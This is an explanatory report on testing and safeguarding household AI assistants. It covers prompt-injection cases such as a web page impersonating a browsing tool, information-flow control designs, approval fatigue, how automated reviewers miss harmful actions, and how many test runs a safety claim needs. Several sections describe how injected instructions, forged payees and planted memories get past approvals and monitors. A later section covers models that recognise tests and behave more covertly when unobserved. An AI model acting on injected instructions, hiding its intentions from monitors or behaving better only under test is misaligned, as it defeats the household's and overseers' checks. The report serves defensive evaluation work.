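Muse's bug bounty provides some outside evidence. By November, Meta had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 submissions, according to eWEEK. Outsiders were finding flaws, but these figures don't measure how many remain, and Meta decides which findings to describe in public.

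In one $90,000 finding, a malicious web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and tricked the agent into taking actions that its safeguards should have blocked. At least some of those safeguards evidently failed once the agent was fooled. Meta says its detectors now catch the original attack and 100 variations of it, but it hasn't published an independent check of this result or a false-alarm rate. Catching a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that the detectors would stop an attacker who adapts.

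An independent audit could provide better evidence. At launch, Meta announced a future version called Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. Until that version is released, company policy keeps Meta's employees out of users' data, according to *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*. Meta promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits but gave no dates for either.

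An audit of the encryption would also not test prompt injection. The key prevents Meta from reading the data, but an attacker who fools the agent can instruct a program that can already read everything. A more relevant audit would give outsiders control of the agent in the current version and publish what they tried, how long they spent and what they broke.

### The Rule of Two

These limits protect one route each, and a provider also has to decide which powers an assistant may hold at once. In October 2025, Meta proposed a simple test called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

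- It processes untrusted content.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act unsupervised. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its last property includes changes as well as outgoing messages, so it also covers the payment card.

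The household could drop any one of the three properties, at a price:

| What the session lacks | What the assistant could still do | What it couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Pay familiar companies from a fixed list | Look for new offers or read strangers' emails |
| Private data and accounts | Request quotes using a browser with no logins | Compare the quotes with the household's bills |
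| Power to change things or communicate | Read the bills and saved copies of offers, then recommend one | Sign up for it |

The last row requires saved copies because opening a live web page is a form of communication. For the row above it, the Frontier Model Forum mentions a "logged out" mode that some developers offer, in which the agent acts without the user's credentials.

The task "Keep my household bills low" needs all three properties. Splitting the work between sessions only partly solves this. If the session that reads comparison sites writes a summary for the session that can pay, the summary can include instructions planted on the sites. It would be safer to pass on only a price, a contract length and a company chosen from a fixed list. The price could still be false, but it couldn't contain an instruction to forward the bank statements.

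An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an assistant with no private data could read a hostile page and send abusive messages to a broadband company. The rule is best understood as a way to identify the sessions that most need further protection.

### CaMeL

Information-flow control allows finer distinctions. Software labels each piece of data by source and sensitivity, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and blocks actions that would break fixed rules about those labels.

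The best-known design for AI agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any untrusted content. If the owner asks the assistant to pay this month's electricity bill, the program might be:

1. Find the latest bill from the electricity company.
2. Extract the amount due.
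3. Pay that amount to the electricity company's account on the owner's list.

The model that writes this plan sees the owner's request but not the email. In the second step, a separate, quarantined model with no tools reads the email. It puts its answer in a variable, a named container that the planning model can use without seeing its contents.

An ordinary program called an interpreter then carries out the plan. It tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every action. The rules might allow payments only to accounts on the owner's list and limit the total to $200.

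If the email contains a hidden command to forward three bank statements, the quarantined model may well be fooled. But it can't send anything, and the plan has no step that forwards statements. At worst, it can return the wrong amount for the bill, and an amount of $900 would exceed the $200 limit.

### Labels and rules

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) explains the labels that such systems use. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds counts as untrusted, so a summary of the owner's notes and a stranger's email is untrusted as a whole.

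A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the assistant combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. If the owner and her sister may read the medical email, and the owner and her husband may read the water bill, only the owner may read a summary of both.

Two rules cover most actions. An action satisfies the trusted-action rule if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. An action that sends data satisfies the permitted-flow rule if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Actions with consequences, such as payments, must satisfy the trusted-action rule. Actions that send data need to satisfy only one of the two, so the owner can still ask the assistant to send her meter reading to a new company.

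Reading an untrusted email taints everything the model does afterwards. CaMeL avoids this by never letting the planning model read the email. FIDES, which Kolluri and colleagues later built on, lets the model either keep the email hidden in a variable or open it and then need approval for consequential actions.

### Fewer interruptions with information-flow control

These designs seemed to make agents less useful, cutting task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because earlier studies scored protected agents on what they completed without human help, but let unprotected agents take any action without approval. In real products, unprotected agents often have to ask before taking consequential actions.

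They therefore propose two measures. The first is the total number of human interventions across the tasks an agent completes, where each action that breaks a rule and would need approval counts as one intervention. The second, TCR@k, is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k interventions, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with none.

PRUDENTIA is an agent built on FIDES. Existing agents aren't given the rules and encounter them only when the software blocks an action, whereas PRUDENTIA's model is given both the rules and the labels. Before opening a hidden variable, it has to explain why this is necessary and list the actions it plans to take next.

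PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse an email, which means declaring the whole email trustworthy. If the user's husband emails her a list of ten household jobs, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

The table shows the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Interventions needed | Tasks completed with no help |
|---|---|---|
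| No information-flow control, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic information-flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

The two existing forms of information-flow control reduced interventions by factors of 1.5 and 2.6 without completing fewer tasks. PRUDENTIA reduced them by a factor of up to 2.9. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

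This is good evidence that strict rules can reduce how many questions an assistant asks. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the baseline agent asked before every consequential action, and a product that asks less often would have less to gain. No real users took part. The researchers counted the approvals each agent would have needed in harmless runs and assumed that a person would grant them, but would refuse during an attack.

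In a second test, on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no human help. But the agent's real task was only to post a comment or upvote a post. It could do that without reading anything an attacker had written, whereas an assistant choosing a broadband contract has to read the offers.

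### Where fixed rules stop helping

The guarantee depends on correct labels and rules. If the software treats every email from the husband's address as trusted, a criminal who breaks into his account can give the assistant orders. If the owner once added a fraudster to her list of payees, the software will let the payment through.

Endorsement carries a similar risk. If the owner endorses her husband's list once and the list is forged, it becomes as powerful as her own instructions. Ten separate approvals would give her ten chances to notice something odd. The rules don't solve the separate problem of how well people handle such requests.

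Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee does not cover a household with a dishonest add-on. The rules do not prevent ordinary mistakes either, since these can happen without any untrusted data.

False data can also cause harm through actions that the rules allow. In the electricity example, a forged bill for $190 would pass the $200 limit, and the household would overpay the right company by $50. The household could recover the money because the company is honest. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes a Muse user whose agent sent his home address to people who had made offers on items he was selling. The agent had permission because he had clicked "allow always" without realizing what it covered.

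Open-ended tasks are the hardest to protect in this way. Paying a known bill takes a few predictable steps, but the steps for keeping bills low depend on what the assistant finds. It has to read the statements to learn that the heat pump runs at peak times, and the offers to learn that a rival is cheaper. A plan written beforehand can't account for these findings. If the assistant plans after reading, its decision counts as tainted under the rules and needs the owner's approval.

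The owner can turn some of this work into rules. She might allow the assistant to switch electricity supplier once a year if the new company is on a list she has checked, the contract has no exit fee, and the quoted saving is at least $10 a month. A false quote could still trigger a bad switch, but only to a company she accepts and with a contract she can leave without a fee. For the heat pump, the assistant would have to explain what it found and ask her.

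## Approval requests and what users catch

When no fixed rule can settle whether an action is safe, most products ask the user to approve it. This safeguard works only if users recognize the requests they should refuse, and there is little evidence on how often they do.

### What Muse and dots ask about

Before Muse sends an email or buys something, it shows the user what it is about to do and waits for approval. Meta requires approval for every purchase. For other tasks, the user can let Muse proceed without asking and choose how long that permission lasts.

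Dots start with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, and users can add Custom Rules. Dots always need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, as Reuters reported at the launch. Custom Rules can't loosen the read-only limits on background research, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*.

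| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Always needs approval | Purchases | Wallet purchases, password changes, permanent deletion |
| Can become a standing permission | Other tasks, for a period the user chooses | Actions that Custom Rules allow |
| What one approval covers | Only what the user approved | For a Wallet purchase, the items, total and card shown |

The last entry for dots comes from The Geek's *OpenAI запустила кошелёк для покупок с ИИ-агентами*.

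A standing permission is broader than a purchase approval because it can cover actions that nobody has thought of yet. If the owner lets Muse answer the broadband company for a week, she approves emails that haven't been written yet. Permissions can also apply in more places than the user expects. Dots share their app permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), so connecting an app to one connects it to all four.

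### How approval fails

After 200 harmless approval requests, the user may stop reading them, because checking the next one feels like a waste of time and approving it takes one tap. Developers call this approval fatigue.

The request may also omit or misstate important details. Suppose the assistant believes the fake electricity discount and asks, "Pay your electricity company $140 and save $12?" The owner has no reason to refuse, because the request repeats the criminal's story. Payment software, rather than the assistant, should therefore fill in the payee and amount, and show that the household has never paid this account. Tom's Guide suggests that a purchase request include shipping, taxes and recurring charges, and that an email request include the exact wording and recipients.

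An approval request can accurately describe a command without revealing that it is harmful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) imagines a software package with instructions for a programming agent to download some files before running the package's tests. The command looks routine, but it runs a program that steals the user's data.

Some harm never triggers an approval request. A dot doing background research can save private notes without asking, so an attacker can plant a false memory without the owner seeing it. The owner may later see only a sensible-looking request that follows from that memory. Harm can also build up through small steps under a standing permission, such as three emails that each give a caller one more piece of the information needed to take over an account.

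### The catch rate

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the user refuses. The number of harmful actions that she approves in a year is

**requests × share that are harmful × (1 − catch rate)**

Suppose a busy assistant sends its owner 40 requests a day, and 1 in 2,000 is harmful. The owner then gets 14,600 requests a year, of which about 7 are harmful. An owner who catches 70% of the harmful ones lets about 2 through each year, while one who catches 95% lets one through about every three years. Neither figure includes harm from actions that never trigger a request.

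A product's approval rate can't show which kind of owner it has. With these numbers, someone who judged every request correctly would still approve 99.95% of them. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

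Other figures from the same company support the suspicion better. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object when there is something worth reading. Many probably reject a plan because they'd prefer a different approach, though, not because it is dangerous. And 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

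### How often people notice

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

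At a 13.6% catch rate, the owner in the example would approve six of the seven harmful requests each year. She might do better than the testers because, unlike them, she would have her own files and money at stake, and because a strange payee is easier to spot than a bad command. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

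Fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked more quickly than others from the start. If so, sending fewer requests would raise the catch rate by less than the drop from 17% to 5% suggests.

Browser makers have faced the same problem. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported that people clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about suspicious security certificates but only about a third of Firefox's. The browsers differed in several ways, but the gap suggests that a warning's design affects how often people ignore it.

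People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), new users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had at least 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

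Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something looks wrong. That may be a good way to supervise a programmer's agent, but a household assistant usually works while its owner is busy elsewhere, and interrupting it after it has sent money is too late. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how much harm these users miss.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that much of the work of oversight happens before the agent acts. The developers set limits in advance, planned the task with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. The owner of a household assistant could set limits and plan tasks when she is free to give them more attention than she would give a request that arrives during a meeting.

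Asking users how carefully they read won't reveal the catch rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people and found that their oversight often lapsed without their realizing it at the time, although they could describe paying less attention.

### Measuring the catch rate in a trial

A provider can measure the catch rate by seeding, or inserting fake harmful requests and counting how many the users refuse. The users are volunteers who agree beforehand to receive some fake requests over the next two months, knowing that approving one will have no effect. They don't know when the fakes will come or what they will look like.

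The fake requests should match the harms on the provider's list. For example, they might change the payee on a familiar bill, add a stranger to an email, hide a yearly renewal in a free trial, or cancel the landline that the grandmother's alarm uses. Each type needs its own catch rate, because an owner who spots every wrong payee may still approve every email that includes a stranger. The volunteers should also get genuine but unusual requests, such as a first payment to a real new supplier, because otherwise someone who refuses everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

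The tester should send some fake requests early in the trial and others after hundreds of ordinary ones, at the hours when the assistant normally sends requests. A volunteer who learns that she has approved a fake will probably read more carefully for a while, so the tester should report results for each volunteer's first fake separately from results for later ones.

The result will probably be somewhat too high, because people look harder for things they expect to find. In the example, a real harmful request arrives about once every 50 days, so adding one fake a week would make harmful requests about eight times as common. A large trial can reduce this problem by showing each volunteer only one or two fakes.

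A comparison with people working alone would also help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to trick their visitors. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent. This design can separate the tricks that fool people even when they work alone from the ones they miss only because an agent is doing the work. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting a recording keep playing and disagreed by skipping ahead. A household trial should require a tap to approve, since otherwise an owner who has left the room would count as having approved.

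### Fewer requests, better chosen

Chen and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. They also recommend previewing the whole plan before any consequential step. A preview would let the owner notice that the assistant plans to sign a new broadband contract without cancelling the old one, which she couldn't see from a request to approve the new contract alone.

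Better selection reduces needless questions, as information-flow control did in the AgentDojo tests. Its effect on the household's safety depends on how many harmful actions it misses and how many of the rest the owner catches. Suppose the product cuts the 40 daily requests to 2, and those 2 include 90% of the harmful ones. The other 10%, about 0.7 a year, now happen without a request. If the owner still catches only 70% of the harmful requests she sees, another 2 a year get through, for a total of 2.7, which is more than before. If she reads the remaining requests carefully and catches 95%, the total falls to about 1.1. She would need to catch 78% to be as safe as before.

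So a provider shouldn't assume that fewer approval requests are safer. It has to repeat the seeded trial with the new selection of requests and include harmful actions that the assistant might take without asking the user.

Some approval requests are still worth keeping. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several earlier systems in which people and agents working together performed better than agents alone. The owner also knows things that nobody has written down, for example that her mother is moving in next month.

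### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second model that checks the first one's actions before they happen. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, allows reading files and editing files inside the user's project without review. For most other actions, a quick filter either allows the action or flags it for a slower second check.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

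The second look blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more over-reach. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. On real cases of over-reach, the quick filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

| Test of auto mode | Size | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real over-reaching actions | 52 | 17% |
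| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| The commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's invented attacks, after improvements | Not stated | 7% |
| Ambiguous requests, tested by university researchers | 128 scenarios, 253 actions | 81% |

The first four results come from Anthropic. The last comes from a stress test by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, as summarized in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used scenarios in which it was unclear how much the user had authorized. Auto mode never sends some kinds of action to its reviewer, and these made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something, which probably explains part of the high miss rate.

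The reviewer seems good at recognizing dangerous commands and much worse at judging whether the user agreed to them. Anthropic found this in its own data too. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague instruction, or approval of a similar action, as consent. Misjudging consent is the more worrying weakness for the household, because "keep my bills low" could seem to authorize almost any cancellation.

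Even so, auto mode did far better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

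The test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against auto mode provides even less evidence of how well the reviewer works. With all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were almost no otherwise successful attacks for the reviewer to stop. The same test provides better evidence about OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

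Other developers publish less. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a reviewer for the programming tool Cursor that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and interrupts the user in about 7% of chats, but the paper doesn't report how often the reviewer approves actions it should block. A reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt anyone, so these figures show how convenient the product is but not how safe it is.

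A fair test would use matched cases, like those in the household's authorization tests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this with 40 scenarios, each in four versions with different authorization. One of the reviewers it tested, PolicyGuard, gave an invalid answer on 67 of the 160 inputs. A product needs a rule for handling invalid answers, and if the request is for a payment, the rule should be to block it.

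### Trusting a second model

An owner who relies on an automated reviewer is trusting one model because she doesn't trust another. Better-chosen requests have the same problem if a model chooses them, since an assistant that doesn't recognize an action as risky won't ask about it. One email can fool both the assistant and its reviewer, so a provider can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

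Developers can make such shared errors less likely by controlling what the reviewer reads. Auto mode's reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. Text in a hostile email therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. But without that material, the reviewer can't always determine where a detail came from, such as whether an account number was on the real bill.

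Cursor's reviewer can open files to check what a command would do, which should help it notice a harmful program but also exposes it to text an attacker may have written. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its monitoring relies partly on a model's written reasoning and works less well when the model leaves out its intentions. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

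Fixed rules can limit how much depends on the second model. Ordinary software could ask the owner to approve every new payee, new contract and cancellation, with neither model able to waive the request. Nothing the assistant reads should be able to change those rules. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a similar protection in Claude Code, where a project's own settings file can't switch on auto mode for the person who opens the project.

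The reviewer would then handle the remaining actions, such as routine emails to the broadband company, where a missed problem usually does less harm. If the owner didn't answer an approval request, the assistant would leave the contract unsigned, even if the offer expired that night.

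## How many tests are enough

Testing gives a provider counts, such as three failures in 500 runs or none in 300, and the provider then has to decide whether they meet the tolerances it set at the start. Zeros are the easiest to misread. An assistant with no failures in 300 runs might never fail, but one that fails once in 400 runs on average would also get through 300 runs without a failure nearly half the time.

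### What a clean record proves

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of independent trials. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance of no failures at all is

**(1 − p)^n**

An assistant with a 1% failure rate would get through 50 trials without a failure about 61% of the time, but through 299 trials slightly less than 5% of the time. By convention, testers rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean record no more than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

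**n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p**

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 299 clean trials. The household's limit of 0.009% for successful attacks, which allows one takeover per 1,000 user-years, takes about 33,000.

This result means that an assistant whose true failure rate is at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. The same clean record can be strong evidence against one failure rate and almost none against another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a safety test with 520 prompts. A model that produced harmful answers 1% of the time would have a clean record in only 0.5% of such tests, but a model that did so 0.1% of the time would have a clean record in 59.4%.

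Assistants that are more reliable than required can also fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 33,000 trials without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail the test about one time in four.

### When a failure appears

If the assistant fails once, the tester has to rule out every rate that could easily produce either no failures or one. This means solving

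**(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05**

which gives n of about 4.7 ÷ p. The requirement rises by 58%, from 299 trials to 473 for the 1% limit and from 33,000 to about 52,000 for the household's. A second failure raises the latter to about 69,000.

The tester has to decide how many failures to allow before starting. Suppose she plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 trials, passing the assistant if it doesn't fail again. This gives the assistant a second chance, so an assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. She also can't fix the fault and keep the earlier trials, because she ran them on the unrepaired assistant.

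*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. Developers can check the results after every run and stop at any point. The method starts from a 1953 estimate of this chance, which divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 1,000 household runs revealed 12 kinds of failure, four of them only once, the estimated chance of a new kind on the next run would be 0.4%.

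This is useful if the provider already has a plan for each known failure. But a leaked letter and a misspelled name each count as one kind of failure, so the provider still has to measure how often serious failures happen.

### Why repeated runs count for less

These calculations assume independent trials. Writing 33,000 different scenarios takes a lot of work, so a tester might write 1,100 and run each one 30 times. But an assistant that recognizes a fake electricity discount on the first run will probably recognize it on most of the other 29.

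The correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With m runs per scenario, the usual correction is to divide the total number of runs by the design effect:

**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

For 30 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5. The 33,000 runs therefore provide only as much information as about 2,100 independent runs, so zero failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.14%, rather than below 0.009%.

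The 0.5 is an assumption, but substantial correlations occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, put 120 prompts to models 20 times each and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Repeating the same scenario soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeating one item can never be worth more than 1 ÷ ρ independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. At a correlation of 0.5, each household scenario is worth at most two independent trials, so meeting the 0.009% limit would take more than 16,500 scenarios, however often the tester ran each one.

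Different scenarios can be related too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating uncertainty from groups of related questions instead of treating every question as independent. If the tester made all 1,100 scenarios from 50 templates, for example, the test could provide as little information as 50 independent trials.

All these corrections are approximate. Kaur calls the design effect a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate. For the household test, that model gives a limit of about 0.07%, half the earlier figure. Counting each scenario as a single trial gives 0.27%. The tester can't tell from a clean record which figure is closest, because without failures she can't measure how they cluster. She would have to take the correlation from an earlier test in which the assistant sometimes failed. Even the lowest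 of the three figures is more than seven times the household's limit.

### Graders that miss failures

A clean record may also contain failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses 10% of failures at random, it detects them at a rate of only 0.9p, so the tester has to divide the limit by 0.9, which raises it from 0.14% to about 0.16%.

The tester can measure the grader's miss rate by planting known failures among the runs. The zero-failure formula applies here too. A grader that catches all of 30 planted failures probably misses fewer than about 10% of failures, but to show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch all of 299.

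Repeated judgments from the same model are a poor substitute for independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* found that ten judgments of an item by one model were worth only one or two independent judgments. Dividing by 0.9 assumes that every failure is equally easy to miss. If the grader never notices private data in a calendar invitation, more runs won't reveal that leak, so the planted failures should include every kind of harm on the provider's list.

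### Ordinary failures and chosen attacks

A tester can estimate the rate of ordinary mistakes by using a random sample of tasks from a defined population. For the household assistant, the population might be the bill-related requests that consenting customers made last month. The result applies to that population, and another tester who draws a random sample from it should get a similar result.

Nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks, because attackers choose their methods after seeing what works. The measured rate therefore applies only to the attackers in the test and the effort they made. Even 33,000 independent trials without a failure would not establish the household's 0.009% attack success rate against a criminal who tries a new kind of attack.

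Counting trials is also harder when the attacker adapts. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts, revising each in light of the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires a different attacker, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over from the first.

A failed attack campaign is better evidence that an assistant is resistant if the same attacker usually succeeds against assistants known to be vulnerable. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable assistants and 10% of resistant ones. Its failure is nine times as likely against a resistant assistant as against a vulnerable one. If it also succeeds against 85% of resistant assistants, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely, and the tester learns little. A provider should therefore test its attackers on a deliberately weakened assistant before relying on a failed campaign as evidence, though this won't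 show what a better attacker could do.

### When the tests don't match real use

Even ordinary tasks give a misleading failure rate if the test mixes them in different proportions from actual use. Suppose half the test tasks are payments, with a 1% failure rate, and half are cancellations, with a 5% failure rate. The overall failure rate in the test is 3%. If households ask for nine payments for every cancellation, the assistant will fail on 1.4% of their tasks.

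*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to correct this by modelling how often each class of situation occurs in use, then re-weighting the test results to match. But re-weighting can't account for a class that the tests left out. If no test includes a bill in the husband's name, the tester has no failure rate for those bills.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Some of this difference is intentional, since ordinary users don't write like attackers, and the comparison doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks. But even if a model passes every test with such prompts, the result doesn't show how it handles ordinary requests.

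### Models that recognize tests

Even a test that closely matches real use can mislead if the model detects a difference and changes its behavior in response. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify a mixture of transcripts as coming from tests or real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three big companies in the study did better than that company's older ones, so this problem may grow.

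A model that can spot a test when asked may not look for tests while paying bills, or act on its suspicions. The evidence on whether such suspicions change behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning decreased it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. A model may even behave worse in a test because it believes that nothing in it is real.

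Suppose the household's model recognized half its tests and never failed those. Its 33,000 clean runs would then count as only 16,500, and the limit would double to about 0.018%. If it recognized every test, a clean record would provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognizing a test and changing behaviour as separate questions. A tester could check for changed behaviour by running each scenario in both an obviously artificial household and one with years of convincing mail. A higher failure rate in the convincing household would be a warning that the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, though the extra mail might also make the task harder. Equal rates would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might recognize both as tests.

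### How long a result lasts

A test result applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested. A new model, a rewritten tool description, a change to the harness, or months of accumulated memories and praise from the owner can all change the failure rate.

Repeating 33,000 trials after every change would be impractical, so the provider needs a quicker way to notice when something has got worse. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends turning each failure found in use into a permanent test. For safety rules, the agent has to pass every repeat of every such test. If one version paid a forged water bill, every later version would have to refuse to pay it. These tests catch old failures that return but are much less likely to find new ones.

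The provider can also run the old and new versions on the same tasks and look only at those where the results differ. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, the new version fails 13 that the old one passed and passes 3 that the old one failed. The success rate drops by only one percentage point, but if the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

A small test can't always show whether an agent is reliable enough, so *AgentAssay* (2026) allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. In its example, an agent needed a pass rate of at least 85%, but after 50 runs its true rate could plausibly have been as low as 78.9%. For an assistant that pays bills, an inconclusive result after an update should lead to more tests or less autonomy. Otherwise a provider could keep the assistant's permissions in place by testing too little.

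### What happened with self-driving cars

The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

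That assumed the cars caused no deaths. If they caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing the difference would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organization RAND, concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. A few million miles could be enough to assess injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

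Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. By its own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. The total is close to the 275 million miles in the original calculation, but Waymo reached it by operating the service, so most of this evidence was not available when it decided to start.

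Developers and regulators also use evidence other than mileage. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo combines several safety methods in a readiness review before it deploys its cars, then monitors whether they still meet the measures it used to approve them. It also expands in stages. In July 2026, it was preparing to offer driverless rides in four new cities, starting with its own employees.

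The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They must also have audited safety management for the system's whole life and show that their simulations are credible (UN News, 2026). The draft rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to session notes published by GlobalAutoRegs.

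Assistants are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a provider can run thousands of fake households at once. But an attacker may study an assistant for months to find out how to make it fail, which other drivers don't do with a car.

### Which thresholds testing can establish

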